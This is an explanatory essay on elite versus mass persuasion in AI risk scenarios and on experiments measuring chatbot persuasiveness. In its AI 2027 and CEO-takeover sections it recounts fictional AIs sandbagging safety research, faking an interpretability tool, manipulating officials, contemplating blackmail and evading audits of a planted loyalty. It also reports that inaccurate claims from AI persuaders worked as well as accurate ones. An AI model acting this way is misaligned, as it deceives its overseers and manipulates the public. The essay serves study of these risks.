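# Persuading a few decision-makers versus moving mass public opinion

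## The two kinds of persuasion, and which one AI 2027 depicts

Political persuasion, the attempt to change what people believe or do by offering reasons, evidence or appeals, takes two main forms. Elite persuasion is a sustained effort to change what a few identified decision-makers, such as officials or executives, believe or decide. Examples include lobbying and office politics inside a company or ministry. Mass persuasion is an effort to shift the opinions or votes of a large population, as election campaigns and propagandists do.

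The distinction matters for AI because the warnings and the experiments mostly concern different kinds of persuasion. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can argue a case fluently, and most experiments on their persuasiveness measure how far a short conversation moves ordinary members of the public. Scenarios in which AI systems take control from humans often depend instead on a committee or a president coming to trust an AI or the people running it. A shift of a few points in a survey is weak evidence about these scenarios until someone works out which parts of the two processes are alike.

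| | Elite persuasion | Mass persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | A few named people, whom the persuader can study one by one | Thousands to millions of people, whom the persuader knows mainly as groups |
| Length of contact | Weeks to years, over many meetings | Usually seconds or minutes, perhaps repeated during a campaign |
| Privacy | Mostly closed meetings, calls and memos, so opponents may never learn what the persuader said | Mostly open, so opponents and journalists can see the message and answer it |
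| Success | One particular decision, such as a committee vote or a signature | A change in a total or an average, such as a poll or an election result |

The two kinds of persuasion sometimes overlap. A chatbot can hold a million private conversations, so mass persuasion no longer has to be public, as it was with television advertisements. A lobbyist may also organise letters from voters to pressure one senator.

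### The steps from message to decision

Both kinds of persuasion pass through the same four steps. Exposure means that a person receives a persuasive message, and acceptance means that the message changes their view. Retention is the share of that change that remains after a given time. Decision means that the person acts on the view, by voting, signing or giving an order.

The success rates at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a population receives a message, a tenth of those people change their view, half of the converts still hold the new view on the day it counts, and half of those act on it. The share of the population that acts is then 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0125, or 1.25 per cent. Among ten million voters, that is 125,000 people, enough to settle a close election. A persuader who needs one particular official would have a one in eighty chance of success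 at the same rates. Persuaders who target decision-makers therefore try to raise each rate for a particular person, starting with access, the chance to put a case directly to the decision-maker or their staff.

Researchers estimate these steps with randomised experiments, in which chance determines who gets the message. In a survey experiment, recruited participants report their opinions before and after a message. A field experiment takes place in real political or working life, often without the subjects knowing they are in a study. Researchers usually report a persuasive effect, which is the average difference in opinion or behaviour between people who got the message and a comparison group. If 45 per cent of the people who got the message support a policy, against 42 per cent of the comparison group, the effect is 3 percentage points. This is a net figure, since some people may have moved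 the other way.

Survey experiments and field experiments cover different steps between exposure and decision. A survey experiment mainly measures acceptance, because the participants have agreed to read or talk, which more or less guarantees exposure. It measures retention only if the researchers ask again later, and it seldom reaches a real decision. A field experiment can cover every step from exposure to decision, but if nothing happens, it is harder to tell which step failed.

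### Who persuades whom in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a forecast in the form of a story. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as it automates its own research and builds AI systems far more capable than any human. About 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people informed the text. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), but that doesn't show whether he was persuaded. Kokotajlo and colleagues consider everything after 2026 much less grounded than what comes before, and they compare guessing the strategy of a smarter-than-human system to predicting the moves of a far better chess player. The scenes below show what a group of informed forecasters found plausible, but they are not evidence that the persuasion would work.

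By September 2027 in the story, OpenBrain depends on Agent-4, an AI that is better at AI research than any human and whose goals differ from the ones its makers intended. The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the press. OpenBrain was already unpopular in July, when 25 per cent of the public approved of it and 60 per cent disapproved. The leak sets off a backlash, which Chinese and Russian propaganda bots amplify, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives.

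In the first persuasion scene, this committee debates whether to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Worried researchers want to stop because Agent-4 may be misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and the whole project now depends on it. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the fictional Chinese rival, is only two months behind. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and offers a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring, with work continuing at almost full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to carry on.

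Humans make every argument in that debate, but Agent-4 has helped keep the evidence inconclusive by quietly underperforming on the small part of safety research that might expose it. The story then branches, and in the "slowdown" ending the same committee votes 6–4 the other way because of immense public pressure and its members' own fears. The same public anger is present in the race ending but does not prevail. *AI 2027* presents the race ending, which was written first, as the course that seemed most plausible, and gives no probability for either vote.

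In the second scene, in November 2027, an AI does the persuading. Agent-4 has designed a successor, Agent-5, whose real purpose is to make the world safe for Agent-4. With access to the company's internal messages and email, Agent-5 works out what evidence would make the committee stop and what would make it more trusting. The committee never sees the first kind and quickly receives polished evidence of the second. A footnote in *AI 2027* gives the example of a fake tool for mechanistic interpretability, the practice of reading an AI's thoughts from its internal workings. The tool gives accurate results in every test case, then falsely reports that the model's thoughts are harmless. Agent-5 copies also build prototypes of what the system could do with more freedom, from running power plants to cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and grants Agent-5 more freedom, but leaves the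 monitoring system in place.

This differs from what most persuasion experiments test. Participants in a survey experiment read arguments that they can discount because they come from a chatbot, while the committee members see what look like instrument readings. It is sensible to trust a tool that has passed every check, and the members are wrong to do so only because the persuader built the tool. The persuader needs very little eloquence. AI 2027 says the task is not especially hard, since the committee has already decided that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since.

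In the third scene, DeepCent has fallen three months behind, and China's General Secretary offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause AI development. He acts partly out of a real fear of misalignment, because Chinese safety researchers have made the case to him. This is successful elite persuasion by humans, and it favours a pause, while events in Washington favour continuing the race. Most of the American public favours talks, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the President why anyone would stop while winning, he nods, and the race continues.

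Humans again do the talking, and Agent-5 influences the President indirectly, through executives it has already impressed. The scene also sets mass opinion against a few people with access to the President, and the people with access prevail in a single exchange. They don't have to change his mind, because his administration was already concentrating on winning the arms race by August. His prior, meaning what a person believes and how firmly before seeing new evidence, favoured the company. Measuring his opinion before and after the conversation would show an effect of about zero, even though the company got what it wanted.

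The fourth scene begins in December 2027, when Agent-5 gets direct access to officials. The system is expensive and few people may use it, but they include cabinet members, military chiefs and the leading figures in Congress. They can talk to its charismatic avatars on video calls, and almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it. AI 2027 predicts that within a few months it would be a trusted adviser to most senior officials, who would feel its loss like losing a laptop and a best friend together. Its usual methods are mild. It shades its advice, plays down arguments for actions that would hurt its interests, and trades favours by passing on what a senator might want in return for support. It would use blackmail only as a last resort, when extremely sure it wouldn't be caught.

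This scene is the least like a short conversation with a stranger. Exposure is total, and retention is hardly a problem when the adviser is back the next morning. A footnote to *AI 2027* describes officials who refuse to use the system. Their colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use Agent-5 then outcompete them. A government can end up full of people who trust an AI even if no official changes their mind, because those who distrusted it have lost their jobs.

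By mid-2028 the authorities accept nearly all of Agent-5's recommendations. It convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and senior officers set aside their discomfort about taking humans out of the loop. Agent-5 overcomes real reluctance here, unlike in the President's case. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

In the race ending, Agent-5 begins persuading the public only in 2028, when OpenBrain releases it publicly and even suspicious people often soften in long conversations with it. AI 2027 puts the last month in which humans had any plausible chance of keeping control at probably December 2027, so elite persuasion decides the outcome and the public is won over afterwards. The slowdown ending does include covert mass persuasion, when OpenBrain releases a superhuman model with secret instructions to improve public feeling about AI.

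### How skilled the persuader has to be

AI 2027 depicts "ordinary corporate politics and ordinary lobbying", done very well. A common objection to scenarios of this kind is that no string of words can make a sensible person betray their country. In a note headed "Superpersuasion", Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are unsure whether even a superintelligence could do that to a typical person, and that they deliberately left it out of the scenario. Agent-5 also has advantages that do not depend on rhetoric. Its advice is better and faster than anyone else's. Many important people already believe a plausible story about why it deserves trust, so it only has to keep supplying support for that story. The people it advises also have other worries, such as voters, jobs, the opposition party and China.

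AI 2027 also says in the note that its story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 were no better at politics, lobbying, strategy and charisma than a typical corporate lobbyist. It says that, if anything, the story understates what superhuman persuasion could do, because the plot uses so little of it.

That claim makes research on human lobbying a fair test of the story. There are many corporate lobbyists, and their successes and failures leave records. If they seldom get the decisions they want from officials who had other plans, then the scenes that require a real change of mind, such as the generals', need more than a typical lobbyist's skill. If they often succeed, these scenes don't require exotic powers. Critics who reject the scenario only because they doubt that AI will ever be hypnotically persuasive are rejecting a claim that AI 2027 does not make.

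But the test is incomplete, because it covers the persuader's skill and not its position. Agent-5 reads the company's internal messages, designed much of the system meant to monitor it, and produces the evidence about its own safety. A closer human comparison would be a tobacco lobbyist who also ran the health ministry's laboratories. Ordinary lobbyists also face rivals of similar ability, and none of them spends hours a day with most of a government at once. Weak results for human lobbying would therefore count against AI 2027's claim about skill without refuting the scenario, since Agent-5 might still persuade officials through its control of information. Strong results would support the claim about skill but would not show that officials would ever give an AI that much access.

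### A scenario that uses both kinds

*How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025), published by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind *AI 2027*, is a companion story in which AI influences both officials and the public. Kastner assumes that AIs end up with the goals their developers give them but outsiders cannot reliably check those goals, that one company has a commanding lead, and that its chief executive wants power. The team's guesses for the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator, if no AI takes over first, range from 2 to 20 per cent.

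The takeover starts with sabotage, and persuasion later protects and extends it. In August 2027 the chief executive uses an unmonitored copy of an earlier model, Agent-3, to train a secret loyalty to himself into the company's future systems. Kastner describes him as already being in an essentially winning position by then. When some members of the government's Oversight Committee consider seizing more power for themselves, Agent-4 talks them out of it by pointing out and exaggerating the risks. Agent-5 and the committee then lobby the government to merge rival AI projects into OpenBrain's. The rival chief executives say they suspect a hidden loyalty, but Agent-5 fools the tests in their audits, and officials put the complaints down to envy.

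The public campaign follows in late 2028. Agent-5 writes the chief executive's speeches and tells him what to post. It also runs the algorithms of most social media sites, or at least writes the code for them, and it gently promotes good stories about him and demotes bad ones. A personality cult grows around him. A member of the previous administration with close ties to him then wins the presidential election and makes him a special adviser. Kastner does not say outright that the AI decided the result, but in the AI Futures Project scenario Agent-5 gives the chief executive and his allies better help than anyone else gets and sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. As special adviser, he replaces the President's other advisers one by one with people loyal to him. Mass persuasion thus helps him gain access to the President, which he then uses to complete his rise through elite persuasion.

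Readers disputed this part in the comments under *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*. One doubted that subtle media manipulation could multiply the odds of such a takeover by more than ten. A tenfold increase would raise a 1 per cent chance to about 9 per cent. The reader compared this to TikTok, which they thought was never in a position to put a much more pro-Chinese candidate in power. They became less sceptical after learning that *AI 2027* rates Agent-5 as wildly superhuman at politics, but still found the politicking in that scenario far milder than in Kastner's. They also thought the race was more than 10 per cent likely to continue despite Chinese concessions, even without AI manipulation. That fits the President's scene, where the company only had to keep him on his existing course.

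Kastner answered that Agent-5 could nudge people all over the internet at once, fitting each nudge to the individual. Kastner had imagined a superhuman politician, but tentatively thought that top human skill might be enough if the system also knew what every actor wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. Another reader objected that nudging large categories of people is a different ability from getting a particular person to do a particular thing. The reader knew of plenty of research on the first, but no evidence that AIs could do the second. Research on lobbying provides evidence that human persuaders can.

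## How many people have to change their minds

The first difference between nudging a large population and getting a particular person to act is arithmetic. Suppose a persuader can make anyone five percentage points more likely to agree. The value of that ability depends on how many people share the decision and how many of them the persuader can reach. The calculations below illustrate this with invented probabilities, not estimates for any real committee or election.

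### Ten votes

In a committee of ten, each member votes yes independently with the same probability p, and a proposal needs at least six yes votes to pass. The chance of exactly k yes votes is C(10, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(10 − k), where C(10, k) is the number of ways to pick k members out of ten. The chance of approval is the sum of these probabilities from k = 6 to k = 10.

| Each member's chance of voting yes | Same chance after persuasion | Chance of approval before | Chance of approval after |
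|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25% | 0.6% | 2.0% |
| 35% | 40% | 9.5% | 16.6% |
| 50% | 55% | 37.7% | 50.4% |
| 65% | 70% | 75.1% | 85.0% |

In the evenly divided committee, raising each member's chance of voting yes by five points raises the chance of approval by almost thirteen points. One member's vote is decisive only when exactly five of the other nine vote yes, which happens about 25 per cent of the time if each has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes. Ten members times five points times a quarter gives 12.5 points, which is nearly all of the gain. If each member's chance is 20 per cent, a vote is decisive less than 2 per cent of the time, so the same persuasion has almost no effect on the outcome.

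A persuader therefore gains most from a closely divided body, like the committee that splits 6–4 in AI 2027 or the Californian air-quality board that split 7–5 over a real proposal. Knowing the likely votes also helps. If five members are sure to vote yes and four are sure to vote no, the persuader can focus on the tenth, whose vote decides the outcome.

### Two million conversations

Luck matters much less in an electorate than in a committee. If ten million people each had an independent 49 per cent chance of voting yes, a referendum would almost always fail, and at 54 per cent it would almost always pass. A five-point effect on everybody would therefore be more likely to change the result in a close referendum than in a committee, but reaching everybody is difficult.

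Suppose the aim is to raise support by one percentage point across a population of ten million adults. If a conversation makes a person five percentage points more likely to agree, 20 per cent of the population must have one (0.20 × 5 = 1), which means two million conversations. At 14 minutes each, they take about 467,000 hours. Meeting each of ten officials for an hour a day over 60 days takes 600 hours, about one-780th as much.

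The figure of 14 minutes is the median conversation length in the first experiment of *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). AI moved average agreement with British policy positions by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. This doesn't mean that 13 more people in a hundred agreed. If it did, conversations with about 8 per cent of the population would be enough, and the total would fall to about 180,000 hours, still 300 times the officials' 600. However, the participants had agreed to talk and reported their views straight afterwards. If half the effect faded before polling day, the hours would double.

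The two totals are not directly comparable. The 600 hours have to come from ten very busy officials, and the calculation assumes nothing about what 60 hours with each would achieve. The 467,000 hours are made up of short conversations with many people, who may be talking to a chatbot anyway. Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, sometimes to discuss politics. Human canvassers talking for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 230 working years to hold these conversations, while an AI system can hold many of them at once. AI removes most of the persuader's labour, but the listeners still have to spend the same amount of time.

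### Colleagues, vetoes and reversals

The calculation for ten independent voters leaves out the fact that committee members talk to each other. In the extreme case, nine members copy the chair. Raising the chair's chance of voting yes from 50 to 55 per cent then raises the committee's chance of approval by the same amount. That is less than the thirteen-point gain with independent members, but the persuader has to work on only one person instead of ten. Deference helps more when the proposal is unpopular. If the chair moves from 20 to 25 per cent, so does the committee, whereas the same shift in ten independent members would raise the chance of approval only from 0.6 to 2.0 per cent. Discussion can also hurt the persuader, because a member who heard an argument in private may repeat it to nine colleagues who find the flaw in it.

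Many decisions also need several bodies to agree. If each of five bodies independently has an 80 per cent chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 33 per cent (0.8 to the fifth power). Making one of them certain to agree raises that to 41 per cent. To raise the combined chance to 80 per cent, the persuader would have to raise each body's chance to nearly 96 per cent.

This protection depends on the bodies judging separately. Five institutions that are controlled by the same party, or take advice from the same AI, will tend to agree or refuse together, and the chance that all five agree to a proposal can come close to 80 per cent. A single AI advising most of a government, like Agent-5 in AI 2027, would weaken these checks even if it were no more persuasive in any one meeting than a human.

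Approval may not last, either. A court can strike a decision down, a successor can repeal it, and a press report can make it too embarrassing to keep. If a decision has a 50 per cent chance of being approved and then a 70 per cent chance of surviving, the persuader has a 35 per cent chance of lasting success. Press reports are a particular risk for private persuasion, because opponents who learn of it late may be angrier than if they had been able to respond at the time. But the possibility of reversal offers little protection against a decision that gives an AI so much control that nobody can remove it.

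Blocking a decision takes fewer people than making one. Six of the ten committee members must vote yes to approve the proposal, so five can block it by voting no. If each member has a 50 per cent chance of voting yes, the proposal fails 62 per cent of the time. A persuader who makes each member five percentage points more likely to vote no raises that to 74 per cent. If five bodies must all agree, the persuader needs only one of them to refuse.

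How many people must be persuaded depends heavily on what happens if nobody makes a decision. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is already using Agent-4 when the committee meets, and if work continues unless a majority stops it, a 5–5 tie is as good for Agent-4 as a win. A rule that let a company deploy such a system only after several independent bodies had approved it would instead favor the AI's critics, because a single refusal would block deployment.

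### From public opinion to policy

Elections and referendums turn opinion directly into a decision. In a two-way race, a one-point shift from one side to the other changes the margin by two points, which can overturn a narrow lead. Between elections, mass persuasion also requires officials to act on the new opinion.

The best-known research on whether policy follows public opinion suggests that it mostly doesn't. Martin Gilens, an American political scientist, collected survey results on 1,779 proposed US policies from 1981 to 2002. He estimated support for each policy among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income, then checked whether the policy became law within four years. When the groups disagreed, policy seemed to follow the affluent and to be almost unrelated to what everyone else wanted. Gilens later reached the same conclusion with the political scientist Benjamin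 Page. If they are right, a campaign that moves only middle-income voters will change policy very little between elections.

Critics first asked how often the rich and the middle class disagree. In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the two groups agree more than 90 per cent of the time, according to Washington Monthly's *To influence policy you have to be more than rich* (2016). When they disagree, the rich win roughly 53 per cent of the time and the middle class 47, according to the essay *No, capitalist liberal democracies – like the US – are not oligarchies*.

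Agreement on that scale helps middle-income voters but not necessarily someone trying to persuade them, because a mass persuader needs officials to respond to the people who changed their minds. In *Reconsidering the Middle*, the political scientist Peter Enns accepted Gilens's point that people on median incomes often get the policies they favour because the affluent want the same ones, which both scholars call "democracy by coincidence". If officials follow the affluent, a campaign that changed the minds of the middle alone would end the coincidence without changing policy.

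*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) undermines the claim that support from the poor doesn't affect which policies pass. It traces Gilens's result to his decision to study only policies on which support differed by more than ten points between income groups. Those 723 policies include some that the affluent liked more and some that the poor liked more. The policies the affluent liked more were more likely to pass at any given level of support among the poor, but they also tended to have less support among the poor. Putting both sets on one graph therefore makes support from the poor seem irrelevant, although within each set, policies more popular with the poor passed more often. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that appears within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

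Enns tested the explanation on 1,000 simulated datasets in which rich and poor had exactly equal influence. Gilens's method gave responsiveness scores of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, compared with 0.02 and 0.46 in the real data. A score of zero means that support makes no difference to a policy's chances. Once Enns allowed for the better average chances of the policies that the affluent preferred, the real scores became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

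That doesn't establish equal influence. When Enns simulated officials who ignored one group entirely, the corrected methods still gave that group a score of about 0.3, because its preferences were so similar to the other group's. Across all the policies, middle-income and affluent people's support has a correlation of 0.94, and no analysis of these data can reliably show which group officials were following.

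Enns therefore treats the public as a whole and compares it with 43 prominent interest groups. Policy tracks both, with coefficients of 2.95 for the public and 2.66 for the groups on comparable scales. When business groups are considered separately, their coefficient is 2.37 and the public's is 3.11, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. These results are still associations, since politicians may share voters' views without responding to them, or may have shaped those views.

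In *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated…”?*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) accepts the methodological point but doubts that it changes the political conclusion much, since policies still pass more easily when the affluent support them more than others do. Enns replies that this is an odd kind of advantage. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut to Medicare, the public health insurance for older Americans. Making such a cut more likely to pass hardly serves the affluent who opposed it. Both agree that the data cannot measure the influence of the very rich, who have the best access to officials. Enns points out that the 90th percentile meant a family income of about $155,000 in 2022, which two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California, might earn together.

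The zero-influence claim looks too strong, but policy responds only slightly to a small change in opinion. Gilens's equation for the affluent, which Enns thinks overstates their influence, gives a policy with 50 per cent support about a 32 per cent chance of becoming law within four years. With 55 per cent support, the chance is about 34 per cent. Even if the whole association were causal, the one-point lift that took 467,000 hours would add less than half a percentage point to the chance of a new law. Larger swings on an issue that voters care about may work differently, as in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, where public pressure changes the committee's vote.

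### What officials think the public wants

Officials can respond only to public opinion as they perceive it, and they judge it poorly. For *Inaccurate Politicians*, Walgrave, Jansen and colleagues interviewed 866 politicians in Belgium, Canada, Germany and Switzerland in 2018 and 2019. They asked politicians in Belgium, Canada and Germany what share of the public supported each of eight current proposals, then compared the answers with surveys of citizens. The Swiss interviews asked only about party voters. The politicians' estimates of public support were off by an average of 17.6 percentage points, compared with 20.9 for ordinary citizens given the same task and about 30 for random guesses.

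The politicians also put the majority on the wrong side 29 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of these mistakes, at least 60 per cent of citizens were on one side, so most were not close calls. Only about one in six of the politicians approached in Canada and Germany took part, but the average number of mistakes there was almost the same as in Belgium, where about three-quarters took part. A one-point change in opinion is tiny compared with errors of this size. Politicians who misjudge the level of opinion might still notice that it is moving, but a single survey cannot test this.

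The errors often lean in one direction. Pilet et al. (2023) found that politicians in the same four countries overestimate how conservative voters are, as earlier research had found in the United States. In foreign policy, elites tend to overestimate how isolationist the public is. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Busby and colleagues, 2025) compared estimates of public opinion from 4,852 American foreign policy professionals with surveys of 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The average estimate was accurate on one of 24 questions. The correlation between estimated and actual support was 0.06, where 1 would mean that estimates rose exactly in step with support. In comparable studies of domestic policy, it ranged from 0.58 to 0.82.

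These professionals consistently underestimated support for working with other countries. In 2018 and 2020, between 94 and 99 per cent of them underestimated how many Americans thought trade was good for the economy. None of the questions concerned AI, but the same stereotype could lead a president's advisers to underestimate public support for an AI treaty like the one China offers in AI 2027. Persuading more of the public to favour such a treaty would do little if the advisers don't see the support it already has.

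Unelected officials and other insiders make a different mistake on domestic issues. In an interview for the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public* (2024), the political scientist Alexander Furnas described a survey of federal officials, lobbyists, court clerks, journalists and similar groups. Respondents overestimated public support for policies they strongly favoured by about 12 points, and underestimated it by about the same amount for policies they strongly opposed. If holding a view leads people to overestimate public support for it, a persuader who privately wins over an official on the merits may also convince the official that voters agree. The survey cannot show which comes first, since insiders may also adopt views they believe are popular.

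Telling legislators what their constituents think can change how they vote. Butler and Nickerson, in *Can learning constituency opinion affect how legislators vote?*, surveyed 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals before a special session in 2008. They sent district-level results to a randomly chosen half of the legislators, who were then much more likely to vote in line with their constituents. Coppock (2014), in *Information Spillovers*, re-examined the experiment because the original analysis did not allow for legislators sharing the results with colleagues. If they did, some of the comparison group also learned the results, and comparing the two halves could understate the effect.

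Correcting officials doesn't always change their minds. In the same Niskanen Center programme, the political scientist Adam Thal reported that politicians overestimate their constituents' financial hardship, and that correcting the error did not really change their opinions. The New Mexico legislators were told what voters wanted from an upcoming vote, which may be why the information had more effect. Their case also shows that public opinion can change a legislator's vote without any voter changing their mind, provided that someone delivers the figures. Butler and Nickerson's figures were accurate, but a legislator with no other poll of the district would find it hard to recognise invented ones.

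## What AI conversations do to members of the public

Changing public opinion itself, rather than an official's impression of it, requires changing many people's minds. Most experiments on AI persuasion test only whether people are persuaded once they are talking to a chatbot. Researchers pay participants to have the conversation and ask for their opinions before and after. The changes are large by the standards of political campaigning, but they mostly fade within months, and campaigns struggle to get voters to talk to a chatbot at all.

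### AI against skilled human persuaders

The experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues found an effect of about 13 points on British policy opinions also compared AI with people who are good at persuasion. The team ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 participants to persuade and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a partner for up to ten turns, and rated the position again. A computer randomly assigned them a human persuader, an AI persuader, or an AI that talked about something neutral. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to persuade by giving information.

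The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to debating champions. All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters picked the ten policy positions. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary online workers competed for a top prize of £1,000, and the debaters and tournament winners also earned more per conversation the closer their persuasive effect came to the AI's.

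| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with a neutral chat (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 online workers, the best of 1,154 in a tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
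| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching tool let the debaters talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's view, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages and made about 54 per cent more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could have been due to chance. Even the best of 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was 9.9 points, four points below the AI's average in the same experiments.

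AI was also better than humans at winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders.

Some rules of the contest probably helped the AI. Human persuaders could not paste in prepared text or type while they waited for a reply. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute (54 words every 95 seconds), far slower than ordinary speech. A lobbyist speaking to a minister in person does not have that handicap. The persuaders were also strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI may not outperform persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts.

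People can agree with a statement without giving anything up, so in the fourth experiment the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people donated after talking to the AI, and those who donated gave more.

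A pound that a researcher has just given someone is easy to give away, and the result may not carry over to larger sums or to votes. The AI also had different instructions here, and gave concrete facts about what a donation achieves, because an earlier experiment, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), had found that effects on attitudes and behaviour can be uncorrelated. Hackenburg and colleagues report that information-dense conversations, which work best on opinions, were less effective in that experiment at getting people to act. A chatbot that moves poll answers by 13 points may therefore have much less effect on what people do on election day.

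### Does the number of claims explain the lead?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead to claim density, the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The AI's messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited some AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' message length and writing speed. Under these limits, the AI's 4.1-point lead over the coached debaters fell to zero (95 per cent confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and the number of claims per conversation dropped from about 37 to about 12.

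Participants' ratings fit this account. When the AI had to slow down, ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much people had learned each fell by about 12 points on a 100-point scale. Ratings of how well it understood them and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, differences in the number of claims accounted statistically for 89 per cent of the differences in average effect.

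Earlier British experiments had similar results. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 people and 707 political issues, and randomly assigned the models eight persuasion strategies. Instructing the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing (arguing from the listener's own values) and deep canvassing (a technique in which human canvassers listen and exchange personal stories) both did worse than the plain instruction. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion.

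All this is good evidence that AI's lead depends on producing a lot of text quickly, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuade people. The limits cut the AI's words and claims and lengthened its response times at the same time, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The slowed-down AI also made about 12 claims per conversation, while the coached debaters made fewer than five, yet the two were equally persuasive. If only the number of claims mattered, the AI should have kept some of its lead.

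American experiments also raise doubt about whether the information-heavy instruction that did best in Britain helps every model. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave models from four companies either that instruction or a plain instruction to persuade. In their November 2025 experiment, the information-heavy instruction seemed to help Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 a little, raising its effect from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, and xAI's Grok 4, from 10.4 to 13.7. But it nearly halved the effect of OpenAI's GPT-5, from 20.4 to 11.0. An older OpenAI model had also done worse with it three months earlier.

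Chen, Kalla and Le then had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasion techniques. Greater use of sources and numbers was not associated with larger changes of opinion. Calls to action, such as suggesting that the person ring their state representative, were associated with the largest changes, though a chatbot may suggest such things more often to people who are already changing their minds. The ratings measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims the chatbot made, so they do not directly refute the British finding. But using more facts evidently does not make every model more persuasive.

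Even where making more claims is associated with more persuasion, there are several possible reasons. Each claim might add a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a given person. Or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing any of them. Which explanation is right matters for elite persuasion, because an official with a knowledgeable staff should be hard to impress with quantity alone but might be easy to persuade with the one right argument.

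Claims do not have to be true to persuade people. In the 2025 British experiments, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. In the later experiments, accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about equal persuasion, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think that their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). Participants in an online study have little reason to check what they hear. Officials can ask someone to check a briefing, though in AI 2027 those checkers would rely on the same AI.

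### Ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked everyone from the first three experiments to rate the same policy positions again, and 2,782 did, a median of ten months after the conversation. Among the conversations covered by this follow-up, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could easily be zero. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained, though the share could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 26 per cent. In the donation experiment neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new £1 decision four and a half months later.

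Shorter follow-ups give a rough idea of how quickly the effect fades. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after a month. A separate American experiment on immigration, described below, found an initial effect of about 13 points, of which about 5 (38 per cent) remained after five weeks. These studies used different models and topics, and nobody has yet measured the whole decline in one group of people. Together they suggest that more than half of the effect disappears in the first month and most of the rest within the year.

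Because the effect fades, an election campaign would need to reach voters late. The fading matters less for elite persuasion if the persuader can come back before each decision, though whether repeated conversations add up is a separate question. Remarkably, some of the effect still lasts ten months after a single 14-minute chat with a stranger. Participants who were only being polite to the researchers would have had little reason to remember which view to favor.

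The follow-up also gives some evidence against the worry that the AI persuaded people simply by overwhelming them with claims. Psychologists have long argued that people who change their minds without thinking hard tend to change them back sooner. If that were how the AI worked, its effect should have faded faster than the humans', but it kept at least as large a share of its initial size.

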